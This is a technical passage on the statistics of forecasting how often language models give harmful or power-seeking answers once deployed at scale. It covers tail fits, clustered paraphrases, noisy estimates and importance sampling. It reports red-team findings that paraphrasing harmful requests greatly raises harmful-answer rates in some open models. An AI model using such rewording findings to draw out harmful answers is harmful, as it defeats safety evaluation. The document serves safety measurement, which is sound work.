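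| Deployment size $n$ | Shape −0.33 | Shape 0 | Shape +0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 62 |

At $n=1{,}000$, where the forecast extends no further than the test, the shapes roughly agree. At $n=100{,}000$, the outer two shapes differ by a factor of ten. Their ratio is the cube root of $10n/m$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the disagreement by 2.15. An error in the tail scale has a milder effect, because it changes the distance by the same percentage however far the line extends.

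With the tail scale held at 0.30, the running example's elicitation probability at $n=100{,}000$ is 0.04 when the shape is −0.33, 0.39 when it is zero, and 0.998 when it is +0.33. Refitting the scale for each shape narrows these differences but doesn't remove them.

Jones and colleagues suggest testing the fit of each extreme-value distribution for each forecast, but ten points are too few for such a test. The large-sample formula implies that a 5% test on nine excesses would detect a shape of +0.33 or −0.33 in fewer than a quarter of studies. Detecting a shape of that size 80% of the time would take roughly 60 to 90 excesses, all from the part of the tail where the model holds.

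### A Gumbel limit reached too slowly

Normal scores have a Gumbel limit, but their log survival curve is still bending at the levels that matter for the forecast, so the limit alone doesn't determine the tail's shape there.

To measure the bend, write $f$ for the density of the scores and $r(u)=S(u)/f(u)$ for the local tail scale at a threshold $u$. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* explains that the derivative $r'(u)$ serves as a local shape, and that a generalized Pareto tail with this shape fits better at a finite threshold than one with the limiting shape. An exponential tail has a constant $r$, so its local shape is zero everywhere. For a standard normal distribution,

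$$r'(u)=u\,r(u)-1,$$

which is −0.13 at the 1-in-100 level and −0.05 at the 1-in-100,000 level. It gets to −0.01 only about ten standard deviations out, a level that one query in $10^{23}$ exceeds. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett noticed the effect in 1928, as *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) recounts: a distribution with a negative shape approximates the maximum of a finite normal sample better than the Gumbel distribution does.

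*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) splits the approximation into steps and shows which of them converge slowly. Treating the number of scores above a high level as a Poisson count introduces an error of order $\log N/N$ for $N$ scores, which soon becomes negligible. Replacing the normal tail with a simpler formula introduces an error of order $1/\log N$, and rescaling the result to the Gumbel form introduces one of order $(\log\log N)^2/\log N$. Going from a thousand scores to a million halves $1/\log N$ but reduces $(\log\log N)^2/\log N$ by only 8%. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) finds that slow convergence is not confined to the Gumbel class and that the speed can be arbitrary under any of the three limits.

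Suppose the running example's scores are normal, with the 1% level at −2.00 and a mean excess of 0.30 above it. The straight line forecasts an elicitation probability of 0.39 at $n=100{,}000$, but the true value is 0.26. At $n=1{,}000{,}000$, the forecast is 0.62 and the true value is 0.42. The forecasts are too high because the true log survival curve bends downward, away from the line.

Letting the shape parameter vary doesn't fix this error. A generalized Pareto tail that matches the normal's local scale and shape at the 1% level keeps a shape of −0.13 throughout, while the normal's local shape moves back toward zero farther out. Its forecast of 0.20 is therefore too low. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* describes some bias as inevitable in extrapolations far beyond the data, because such extrapolations assume that a property of the limit holds at an ordinary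 threshold.

For a safety forecast, overshooting is the better error. There is some evidence that real scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution. When Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, its forecasts of the worst query were usually too low, whereas the straight line's forecasts were more often too high. However, the normal fit takes its spread from the bulk of the scores, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to the curvature of the tail.

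A tail can also bend upward. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, perhaps in a language that safety training neglected, and has an elicitation probability of 0.99. Then $Q(100{,}000)$ is 0.99. But 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 queries would contain none of this kind. Its ten highest scores would then look the same as before, and the exact interval in the running example would still end at 0.92. No refinement of the interval would help, because those ten scores would be the same whether or not the unusual queries existed.

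### How many points to fit

Fitting more than ten scores narrows the interval, possibly around the wrong value. The table gives approximate results for forecasts at $n=100{,}000$ from 1,000 normally distributed scores, using the mean excess and its chi-square interval. Errors are in standard deviations of the scores.

| Scores fitted | Average overshoot | Random error | Total error (root mean square) | Coverage of the 95% interval |
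|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 82% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 38% |
| 100 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.43 | 2% |

Ten points and twenty points give the same total error, but the interval from twenty covers the truth less often. The interval reflects only random error, so it narrows as points are added, even though the bias grows. A developer who picks the number of points that gives the best forecast may therefore get a worse interval than one who accepts a noisier forecast. Ten points is a reasonable choice for normal scores but wastes data if the tail is exactly exponential, and the developer can't tell from ten scores which case applies.

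Analysts usually choose a threshold by plotting the estimated shape against the threshold and picking the lowest value above which the estimate seems stable. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* notes that different viewers may choose rather different thresholds from the same plot. Flood peaks on the River Nidd in England are a well-known difficult case. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, report that for the 154 peaks, low thresholds give a shape near +0.5, which implies a very heavy tail, while high thresholds give one near −0.5, which implies a firm upper limit.

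Murphy and colleagues automate the choice of threshold. For each candidate, they resample the excesses many times, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to each resample, and measure the average distance between the fitted quantiles and the resample's quantiles. They then choose the threshold with the smallest average distance. This penalizes low thresholds, where the distribution fits poorly, and high thresholds, where the fit is unstable.

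An automatic choice is still a choice based on noisy data, and an interval computed as if the threshold had been known in advance is too narrow. Their remedy is a double bootstrap:

1. Resample the whole dataset with replacement.
2. Run the automatic selection again on the resample, which may choose a different threshold.
3. Fit the tail above that threshold, simulate new excesses from the fit, and refit to each simulated set.
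4. Repeat, pool all the resulting forecasts, and take percentiles.

Murphy and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 values whose tail was exactly generalized Pareto above a threshold that the method had to find. The 95% intervals that treated the selected threshold as known contained the true quantile in 79% to 83% of datasets, for quantiles at the 1-in-1,000 to 1-in-100,000 levels. The double bootstrap raised coverage to 94% to 95% but made the intervals about 50% to 60% wider.

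Normal data were harder. With 2,000 values, the coverage of intervals that ignored threshold uncertainty fell from 75% at the 1-in-2,000 level to 51% at the 1-in-200,000 level. The double bootstrap raised these figures to 87% and 76%. Murphy and colleagues suggest that no threshold in a sample of realistic size is high enough to remove the bias for normal data. Resampling can show how much the answer depends on the threshold, but it can't reveal an error that all the thresholds share. A developer applying the procedure to a language model would also have to allow thresholds well below the tenth score, because resampling only ten scores produces the ties described earlier.

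A Bayesian analysis can instead average the predictive distributions from several thresholds. If two thresholds fit about equally well but give different forecasts, the average is wide enough to include both. The weights for this average can't come from comparing ordinary likelihoods, because a fit to 50 scores and a fit to ten describe different data. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* avoids this problem by comparing all candidate thresholds on the same extreme observations. It leaves out one observation at a time and checks how well the rest predict values above the highest candidate threshold.

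*Flexible extreme thresholds through generalised Bayesian model averaging* (2025) argues that combining models can reduce bias as well as express uncertainty. Its proofs assume that the best threshold lies within the range of candidates, and it recommends spacing the candidates widely enough that the models differ. For exponential fits to normal scores, every candidate in the table above overshoots, so any average of them overshoots too. Averaging over shapes as well as thresholds would help, but the interval would then be wide and depend on the prior, as the free-shape interval does.

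### Repeated attempts and the limits of counting

In the example of the unusual queries, two different populations would usually produce the same test results. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves a stronger result for a related problem, in which two populations produce the same results with exactly the same probabilities, however many tasks the developer tests.

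Their problem concerns repeated attempts at a task. A developer gives a model many tasks, lets it try each one $t$ times, counts the successes, and wants to know what would happen with a larger number of attempts $T$. In a capability test a success is a correct solution. In a safety test it could be a harmful answer to a request that a user keeps resubmitting. If $p$ is a task's success probability, the share of tasks still unsolved after $T$ attempts is, on average,

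$$R(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^T\right].$$

Suppose the developer tries each task once and half the attempts succeed. Every task might have a success probability of 0.5, so that 1,000 attempts per task would solve nearly all of them. Or half the tasks could be trivial and the other half impossible, so that 1,000 attempts per task would still leave half unsolved. The counts look the same in both cases, and adding more tasks doesn't help tell them apart.

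The probability of exactly $c$ successes in $t$ attempts is the average of $\binom{t}{c}p^c(1-p)^{t-c}$, a polynomial in $p$ of degree $t$. The counts therefore determine only the first $t$ moments of the distribution of $p$, which are the averages of $p, p^2,\dots,p^t$. $R(T)$ depends on the average of $(1-p)^T$, which expands into powers of $p$ up to $p^T$. When $T\le t$, the counts determine $R(T)$. When $T>t$, $R(T)$ also depends on moments that the counts do not determine, so a range of values is generally compatible with the counts, except when the known moments permit only one distribution.

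Singh and Singh give two constructions to show how different the compatible distributions can be. The first compares success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a distribution on a finite set of values, chosen by Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a numerical integration method, so that the first $t$ moments agree. For example, with three attempts per task, the even spread gives zero, one, two and three successes equally often, and so does a population in which half the tasks have a success probability of 0.211 and half have 0.789. After 50 attempts, the even spread leaves one task in 51 unsolved, while the two-value population leaves about one in 290,000. The unsolved share falls as a power of $T$ with the even spread, but eventually falls exponentially with the finite set. When Singh and Singh repeat the construction for 64 attempts, the count distributions agree to machine precision.

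The second construction keeps the power law but changes its constant. It adds a small Legendre polynomial term of degree $t+1$ to the uniform distribution, which leaves the first $t$ moments unchanged. With 64 attempts, two populations can have identical counts and the same exponent even though one has five times as many tasks near zero success probability, so their unsolved shares eventually differ by a factor of five. A variant changes the exponent from 2 to 1. A power law fitted to the counts may be a good guess, but the counts alone don't establish its exponent or its constant.

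Singh and Singh examined how much this matters in practice, using a public dataset from Brown and colleagues in which Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each task. They calculated the results that a test with only 16 attempts per task would give if it had unlimited tasks of the same kind. They then found the lowest and highest share of tasks that could remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given those results.

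| Tasks and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range allowed by 16 attempts | Highest ÷ lowest | Range allowed by 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), 8B model | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), 70B model | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 70B model | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | Practically one value |
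| Programming contests (CodeContests), 70B model | 71% | 50% to 78% | 1.5 | Practically one value |

These ranges contain no sampling error, since the calculation assumes unlimited tasks. Going from 16 to 64 attempts narrows them greatly, so the limit is less severe in practice than one might expect from the theorem. The width also depends on details of the distribution that a developer wouldn't normally know. In the school mathematics set, one task with a success rate of 13 in 10,000 accounts for all the remaining failures, and every other task has a rate above 20%, so the counts isolate the hard task. When Singh and Singh changed only the easy tasks in an artificial test, the relative width of the range varied by a factor of 28 at 16 attempts and by more than $10^{16}$ at 64.

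For a real test with a limited number of tasks, they offer a deliberately cautious bound. Count the tasks with no success in $t$ attempts and compute the Clopper-Pearson interval, from $a$ to $b$, for the share of such tasks. Then, with at least the same confidence,

$$a^{T/t}\le R(T)\le b.$$

The upper limit holds because extra attempts can't make a solved task unsolved. The lower limit is the case where all tasks are equally hard, which makes failures disappear fastest. The bound needs no model of how difficulty varies, but it is very wide. For the 8B model on competition mathematics, the typical 95% interval from 16 attempts ran from nearly zero to 42%, and the true value was 6.7%.

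In the repeated-attempts setting, testing more tasks never determines the answer, but when extrapolating to more queries, a large enough evaluation puts the 1-in-100,000 level of $Q(n)$ inside the data. The moment limit also doesn't apply to most of the results from Jones and colleagues, because they usually computed each query's elicitation probability directly from the model's output probabilities instead of estimating it from counts. The limit becomes relevant when a tester estimates elicitation probabilities from a fixed number of sampled answers, and it then affects the three risks differently. The aggregate risk, averaged over random deployments, equals $1-(1-\mathbb{E}[p])^n$. This involves only the first moment, so one answer per query is enough to determine it in principle. The worst-query risk depends on the whole upper tail.

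### Why assumption-free intervals become infinite

Conformal prediction uses ranks instead of a tail model, so 1,000 test queries can't support an error rate below about one in a thousand. A new query from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order, so it exceeds every test score with probability 1/1,001. If a developer wants a smaller error rate, no test score is high enough to serve as the upper limit, and the method returns infinity, which corresponds to 1 on the probability scale.

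By the same argument, the highest of all $m+n$ scores falls in the test with probability $m/(m+n)$, which is about 1% for 1,000 test queries and 100,000 deployment queries. To use the highest test score as a 95% bound on the worst deployment query's score, the developer would have to test 19 times as many queries as the deployment will receive.

The tail model in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* is a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the highest held-out scores. Its conservative margin comes from using the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile instead of the fitted quantile itself. If the interval has confidence $1-\alpha_2$ and the quantile is the level that a new score exceeds with probability $\alpha_1$, the resulting bound covers a new observation with probability at least

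$$(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2).$$

The proof requires the confidence interval to have its stated coverage. The method's coverage is therefore only as good as the interval's, which depends on the tail model and the sample size.

In the paper's simulations, calibration sets had 1,000 to 10,000 points, the permitted error was between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, and the fit used the top 5% of scores. Bounds from the fitted quantile alone were often too low in small samples. Bounds from profile likelihood were the most conservative and reached the target coverage in every scenario when the underlying prediction model was exact. But with 1,000 points and the smallest permitted error, the computation had numerical problems in up to 85% of repetitions. With normally distributed noise, the bounds based on confidence intervals always covered more than necessary. This is consistent with the low coverage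 that Murphy and colleagues found for normal data, because the confidence levels here are so extreme that the extra width probably outweighs the bias.

With only ten scores, that caution makes the interval nearly uninformative. Suppose the developer in the running example wants an upper bound that the next query exceeds with probability one in 100,000, and splits the permitted error equally between $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Even if the tail is known to be exponential, the exact confidence interval gives a bound above 0.999999. The Bayesian predictive bound, which has the right coverage under the same assumption, is 0.72.

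### Forecasts that state their condition

Every forecast beyond the data needs some assumption, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* describes those of extreme value theory as comparatively mild. Singh and Singh don't reject power laws or other parametric forecasts. They regard success on held-out data as real evidence of a forecast's predictive accuracy under a model, and ask developers to report it separately from what the data alone determine.

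In the running example, a developer could report three results:

- **Direct estimate:** with 95% confidence, fewer than one query in 334 has an elicitation probability above 4.25%, the highest value in the test.
- **Range without a tail model:** $Q(100{,}000)$ lies between 4.25% and 100%, with 99% confidence. The lower limit holds because 1,000 queries have only a 1% chance of including one above $Q(100{,}000)$.
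- **Forecast conditional on an exponential tail:** the estimate is 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.92.

The free-shape likelihood interval, from 0.04 to above 0.9999, is almost identical to the range without any tail model. For these ten scores, nearly all the precision of the conditional forecast comes from fixing the shape at zero.

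## Similar queries and noisy risk measurements

Besides an exponential tail, the exact interval of 0.10 to 0.92 requires independent queries and exactly known elicitation probabilities. Evaluation sets often provide neither.

To forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar actions, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 99,225 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. It wrote 35 prompts for each of the 2,835 combinations of 21 domains, 15 tones, 3 levels of specificity and 3 levels of grounding. Prompts from the same combination are likely to have similar elicitation probabilities. For the misuse queries, Jones and colleagues instead gave a query-writing model a single instruction for each dangerous substance and sampled 100,000 queries from it independently.

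### When similar queries are dependent

A sample can be independent even if the population consists of families of similar queries. Suppose a developer draws each of 1,000 prompts at random from the whole grid, and the deployment prompts come from the same grid. The draws are then independent, apart from a negligible effect of the grid's finite size. The ten riskiest may all be medical prompts in a blunt tone, but the riskiest deployment prompts will probably be of that kind too.

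Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, finds the same for simpler quantities. Anglin simulates texts written by many people and a classifier that is more accurate on some people's writing than on others'. When the texts were a simple random sample of the population, ordinary intervals for the classifier's accuracy had about 95% coverage, even though many people contributed more than one text.

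Dependence becomes a problem when the developer samples whole families, or when deployment includes families that the test did not. Suppose the 1,000 test queries are 40 requests in 25 wordings each, and future users will make other requests. The result then depends on which 40 requests the developer chose, and adding more wordings of the same 40 can't reduce that uncertainty. Likewise, if customers work in domains outside the grid, the independent units are the 21 domains.

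The misuse queries are independent given the instruction that produced them, but another instruction could give a different tail. Jones and colleagues added a second instruction in one experiment because it made jailbreaking harder. Sampling more queries from one instruction does not help estimate how much the tail varies between instructions.

### How many points the ten are worth

Suppose the ten scores in the running example came from the 40 requests. Request A produced the scores ranked 1, 3, 4 and 7, request B produced those ranked 2, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and request C produced the one ranked 9. The plot still shows ten points close to a line, but they come from only three requests.

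The extremal index $\theta$ measures how dependence affects a maximum. If $F$ is the distribution of a single score, then for a high level $u$

$$\Pr(\text{highest of } m \text{ scores}\le u)\approx F(u)^{\theta m}.$$

The highest of $m$ dependent scores therefore behaves like the highest of $\theta m$ independent ones. An index of 1 means high scores don't cluster. Among families with at least one high score, the average number of high scores per family is $1/\theta$. Here ten high scores fall in three families, so the estimate is $\theta=3/10$.

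If deployment queries cluster in the same way, 100,000 of them behave like 30,000 independent ones. With the tail scale known to be 0.30, clustering lowers the median elicitation probability of the worst query from 0.43 to 0.30. Clustering makes the worst query less extreme for a given $Q$, but it also makes $Q$ harder to estimate.

The loss of precision depends on a different average. Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, show that dependence over time multiplies the large-sample variance of the estimated tail shape by a factor that we can call $R$. Translated to families, $R$ is the expected number of high scores in a query's family, counting its own, given that the query itself scores high. In the example, four queries belong to a group of four, five to a group of five, and one stands alone:

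$$R\approx\frac{4^2+5^2+1^2}{10}=4.2.$$

The ten points are worth about $10/4.2=2.4$ independent ones. This is fewer than the three families because they contribute unequally.

The same factor applies to the mean excess in large samples. Dividing the nine excesses by 4.2 leaves about two, so a rough interval uses a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom instead of 18. The limits for the tail scale widen from 0.57 and 2.19 times the estimate to 0.36 and 8.3 times. The forecast interval at $n=100{,}000$ then runs from 0.03 to above 0.9999, which is hardly narrower than the range without a tail model.

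For an average, survey statisticians measure the same loss with the design effect, $1+\rho(B-1)$, where $B$ is the family size and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of a family. But this correlation alone doesn't determine how strongly extreme scores cluster. Suppose scores are normal and two wordings of a request have a correlation of 0.8. If one wording scores in the top 1%, the other does too with probability 38%. For the top 1 in 100,000, that probability is 14%. The test's highest scores can therefore cluster more strongly than scores at the level being forecast.

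With 25 wordings per request and this correlation, if a query is in the top 1%, on average nine of the other 24 wordings of the same request are too. Most of the ten highest scores then tend to come from one or two requests. The factor $R$ is about 10, so by the large-sample formula the ten points carry about as much information as one independent point.

### Resampling families or keeping their maxima

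The cluster bootstrap resamples whole families instead of individual queries. In the example, the developer draws 40 requests with replacement from the 40 tested, keeps all 25 wordings of each, and refits the tail to the ten highest scores. The mix of families therefore varies between resamples, as it would between evaluations.

But the cluster bootstrap makes the problem of ties worse. Request A is missing from 36% of resamples, and A and B are both missing from 13%. When a resample contains B twice, each of B's high scores appears twice. The forecasts therefore fall into a few clumps that depend mainly on how often A and B appear.

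Anglin measured the cluster bootstrap's coverage for a proportion rather than a tail quantile. The simulated classifier was right 90% of the time on average, each person contributed about 30 texts, and the within-person correlation was about 0.1. Ignoring the grouping by person reduced the coverage of one standard 95% interval to about 65%. The cluster bootstrap's coverage stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

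Resampling texts within each resampled person, which Anglin calls the hierarchical bootstrap, helped. So did adding an artificial person with one success and one failure, which keeps the bootstrap from treating a nearly perfect record as certain. With 20 people and the artificial person, the cluster bootstrap reached 91.7% and the hierarchical bootstrap 94.7%. A formula using the effective sample size and the number of people also reached 94.7%. With only about three texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap gave wider intervals than necessary.

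Twenty people are still far more than the three requests in the top ten. Resampling within families would also add more tied values to a tail fit, and no artificial family could provide a realistic extreme score.

Another approach, declustering, keeps only the highest score in each family. If the requests are independent, so are the 40 maxima. The developer can fit the tail to the ten highest of the 40 and forecast the worst query without estimating an extremal index. A deployment of 100,000 queries with 25 wordings per request contains 4,000 requests, and about $4{,}000\times10/40=1{,}000$ of them would exceed the tenth-highest maximum, which is the same extrapolation factor as before.

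The drawback is that the fit now uses the riskiest quarter of the requests instead of the top 1% of the queries, so the exponential form has to hold over a much larger part of the distribution. The forecast also assumes that future users will try about 25 wordings of each request. If they try fewer, the family maxima overstate the risk. To keep ten maxima within the top 1% of requests, the developer would need 1,000 requests, and with a fixed budget that means testing one wording of each.

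### Modeling the families

A hierarchical model describes the variation between families and within them separately. A simple version writes the score of wording $j$ of request $i$ as

$$\psi_{ij}=\mu+a_i+e_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the request's own level and $e_{ij}$ is the effect of the wording. A Bayesian puts priors on $\mu$ and on the spread of both terms. Predicting the worst query works as it did for a single tail, except that each posterior draw generates new requests and new wordings. The simulation can use any number of wordings per request, so it also handles a deployment whose users rephrase less often than the tester did.

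The model uses all 1,000 scores, but only 40 requests inform the distribution of $a_i$. If the model treats $a_i$ as normal, that assumption determines how risky it predicts the worst of several thousand new requests can be. Unlike a tail fit, this model depends on modeling the bulk of the scores.

Families may also differ in the scale of their tails, which changes the shape of the combined tail. Suppose each family has an exponential tail with rate $\lambda$, the reciprocal of its tail scale, and the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$ and rate $\beta$ among queries above the threshold. Averaging over families gives

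$$\Pr(\text{excess}>x)=\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda x}\right]=\left(1+\frac{x}{\beta}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

This is a generalized Pareto tail with shape $1/\alpha$. If the standard deviation of the rates is half their mean, then $\alpha=4$ and the shape is 0.25. If the running example's mean excess stays at 0.30, the forecast at $n=100{,}000$ rises from 0.39 to 0.89. The combined tail can therefore bend upward even when the tail within every family is a straight line.

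### Stretching the posterior

An ordinary posterior treats the excesses as independent, so it is too narrow when they aren't. To correct this, Carl and colleagues estimate the real sampling variance from how unevenly high values fall across blocks of time, then stretch the posterior around the maximum likelihood estimate until its spread matches that variance. Chandler and Bate proposed a similar stretch in 2007 for likelihood intervals from clustered data. Carl and colleagues apply a second stretch to the extreme quantile, because the first leaves out the error in the threshold.

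They tested the method on 5,000 simulated series of each type. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for the level that an average of one value per series exceeds. The last column gives the coverage of the textbook symmetric interval, with its standard error corrected for dependence.

| Simulated data | Values fitted | Unadjusted posterior | Adjusted posterior | Symmetric interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
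| Autoregressive series | 25 of 1,000 | 42% | 77% | 41% |
| Autoregressive series | 400 of 4,000 | 45% | 92% | 72% |
| Autoregressive moving-average series | 25 of 1,000 | 57% | 87% | 51% |
| Series with changing volatility | 25 of 1,000 | 80% | 92% | 67% |
| Independent errors around a predictable series | 25 of 1,000 | 93% | 88% | 76% |

The adjustment greatly improves coverage when the data are dependent, but only to 77%, still well short of 95%. With independent errors it lowers coverage by five percentage points, so a developer shouldn't apply it automatically. Without the adjustment, the posterior's coverage for the autoregressive series barely changes between 25 and 400 fitted values, so more data alone doesn't help.

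The variance correction also applies to families of prompts. The developer knows where each family begins and ends, so they don't need to choose a block length. For the 40 requests, the variance formula from Carl and colleagues gives $R=3.95$, close to the simple estimate of 4.2. The stretch factor is $\sqrt{R}$, about 2.

The stretch works poorly with ten points. It widens the credible interval from 0.57–2.19 times the estimated tail scale to 0.15–3.4 times, which gives forecast limits of 0.004 and 0.993. The lower limit is implausible because one of the 1,000 tested queries already had a probability of 4.25%. Stretching on the log scale gives forecast limits of 0.02 and 0.9996. The theory guarantees coverage only as the number of fitted values grows, so it gives no reason to prefer either scale. The value of $R$ is also very uncertain because it depends on three requests.

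The simulations were also easier in one respect than a deployment forecast. They fitted at least 25 values and estimated a level near the edge of the data, whereas the running example fits ten values and extrapolates a hundred times farther.

### Probabilities estimated from samples

When the developer has to estimate elicitation probabilities by sampling answers, small probabilities are often estimated as zero. With 100 answers, a query with elicitation probability $p$ produces no failures with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which is 37% for $p=1\%$, 50% for $p=0.69\%$ and 90% for $p=0.1\%$. An estimate of zero has a score of minus infinity, so the developer can't plot it. The lowest nonzero estimate from 100 answers is 1%.

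Suppose the running example's ten highest probabilities are correct and each of the other 990 queries has a probability of 0.03%. After 100 answers per query, about 33 queries will show the behavior at least once, but only about three of them will be among the ten riskiest. The other 30 will show it by chance, and nearly all of them will have an estimated probability of 1%, more than 30 times the true value. A developer who picks the ten highest estimates will mostly pick from these 30. Drawing 500 answers per query, as Jones and colleagues sometimes did, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

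For a query that fails often enough to measure, the standard error of the score from $s$ answers is approximately

$$\frac{1}{-\log p}\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{s\,p}}.$$

With 100 answers, the risk measurement for the riskiest query in the example has a standard error of 0.15, which is half the tail scale. With 10,000 answers, that standard error falls to 0.015, but the tenth-riskiest query still has a standard error of 0.05, which is larger than the gap between the ninth and tenth queries.

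If every score in an exponential tail has normal noise with the same standard deviation $\tau$, the line moves right by $\tau^2/(2\sigma)$ but keeps its slope. With $\tau=0.15$ and $\sigma=0.30$, the forecast rises only from 0.39 to 0.41. The forecast error that noise causes at 100 answers comes mainly from low-risk queries, whose noise is much larger and very skewed.

The developer can remove the selection bias by choosing the riskiest queries with one batch of answers and estimating their probabilities with a new batch. The new estimates are unbiased because the luck that got a query selected doesn't affect the new answers. This method still misses risky queries whose estimated probabilities were zero in the first batch. Jones and colleagues suggest a related way to save computation by stopping sampling early for queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

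Errors by the judge, usually another language model, don't shrink with more samples. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. All ten probabilities in the example then rise, yet the forecast falls from 0.39 to 0.24, because the error raises the lowest of the ten scores more than the highest and makes the tail look shorter. The forecast can therefore underestimate deployment risk even when every measurement is too high.

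### Carrying the noise into an interval

Each interval method can account for sampling noise, but doing so requires information about queries outside the top ten, because any query may be in or out of the top ten by chance.

In a nonparametric bootstrap, the developer resamples the queries, draws a new count of failures for each from its estimated probability, and selects the top ten again. Queries with no observed failures get zero failures in every resample, so the bootstrap doesn't capture the chance that some of them are risky. Adding Anglin's artificial success and failure would be a bad fix, because it would raise the estimated probability for every such query to about 1%.

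The parametric bootstrap starts with true scores for all 1,000 queries, generates 100 answers for each, estimates the probabilities and repeats the selection and the fit. This reproduces the selection bias, so the developer can correct for it. The method requires a model for the queries below the threshold as well as for the tail.

**Profile likelihood.** The likelihood has to average over the true scores, which the developer hasn't observed. If query $i$ failed $c_i$ times in $s$ answers and scores have density $f$, with $\phi$ standing for all its parameters, then

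$$L(\phi)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\int\binom{s}{c_i}p(\psi)^{c_i}\{1-p(\psi)\}^{s-c_i}f(\psi\mid\phi)\,d\psi, \qquad p(\psi)=\exp(-e^{-\psi}).$$

The developer profiles this function in the usual way. Queries with no failures also help estimate the tail, because a heavy tail would have produced more failures among them.

**Bayesian methods.** A Bayesian model treats each query's true score as unknown and pulls estimates that are extreme by chance toward the rest of the population. In the example with 990 queries at 0.03%, queries that failed once in 100 answers have an average true failure probability of 0.07%, compared with the measured 1%. If families also matter, the model can include the request's level $a_i$.

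### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

A tester can also reduce the noise in each query's risk measurement. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling for this. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweight them to get an unbiased estimate of the query's elicitation probability under the original model.

Across the 313 harmful requests and five open models, most estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed closely with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across the benchmarks, importance sampling matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. On questions designed to draw flattery or invented facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarest behavior.

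The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities because the comparison leaves out requests with no failures in the 10,000 ordinary samples, which give no usable reference value. An unbiased estimate can also be too low most of the time if much of the risk comes from a few answers that have very large weights and are rarely sampled. An interval for the forecast should therefore use the variation in the weighted samples instead of the binomial formula. Even that interval will be too narrow if the altered model almost never produces some kinds of failure. The method also requires access to the model's parameters.

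The reference values also have measurement error. For a request that fails 10 times in 10,000 answers, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. (Angell and colleagues print the upper limit as 0.00018, which must be a misprint because it is below the lower limit.) On the score scale, the interval is 0.19 wide, almost two-thirds of the running example's tail scale.

Angell and colleagues then studied how wording affects risk. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. Grok-3 refused four of the 313 requests, leaving 309 with a total of 7,725 paraphrases. Rewording often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 0.28 with the riskiest paraphrase. The difference in score is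 2.5, more than eight times the tail scale in the running example.

Picking the highest of 25 estimates favors those that are high by chance, but fresh samples confirmed the effect. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer within 100 attempts to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their riskiest paraphrase. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the shares were 5% and 31%.

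These results suggest that paraphrases are less alike than the correlation of 0.8 in the earlier example implies. If wording matters this much, the ten riskiest queries may come from many requests, and extra paraphrases add real information. Angell and colleagues don't report how much of the variation is between requests and how much is within them, so we can't determine $R$ from their results.

### Predicting unseen queries or unseen requests

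In a final experiment, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to an evaluation set and the other 70% to a deployment set. They used the evaluation set to predict the probability that the worst of $n$ new queries would exceed various risk thresholds. The predictions closely matched the results in the deployment set.

Neither their description of the experiment nor its appendix mentions keeping paraphrases of the same request together. If the split was by individual paraphrase, almost every request had paraphrases in both sets, with an average of 7 or 8 in the evaluation set and 17 or 18 in the deployment set. In that case, the experiment shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, but it doesn't test new requests, whose risk may vary more.

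The experiment also didn't test a tail extrapolation. Angell and colleagues used the observed distribution of risks in the evaluation set, which assigns no probability to risks above the highest one observed. The deployment set was only a little more than twice as large, so there was little need to extrapolate. The formula in their appendix assumes that deployment queries are independent, which is reasonable for random draws from the pool of paraphrases but not for a user who keeps rewording one request.

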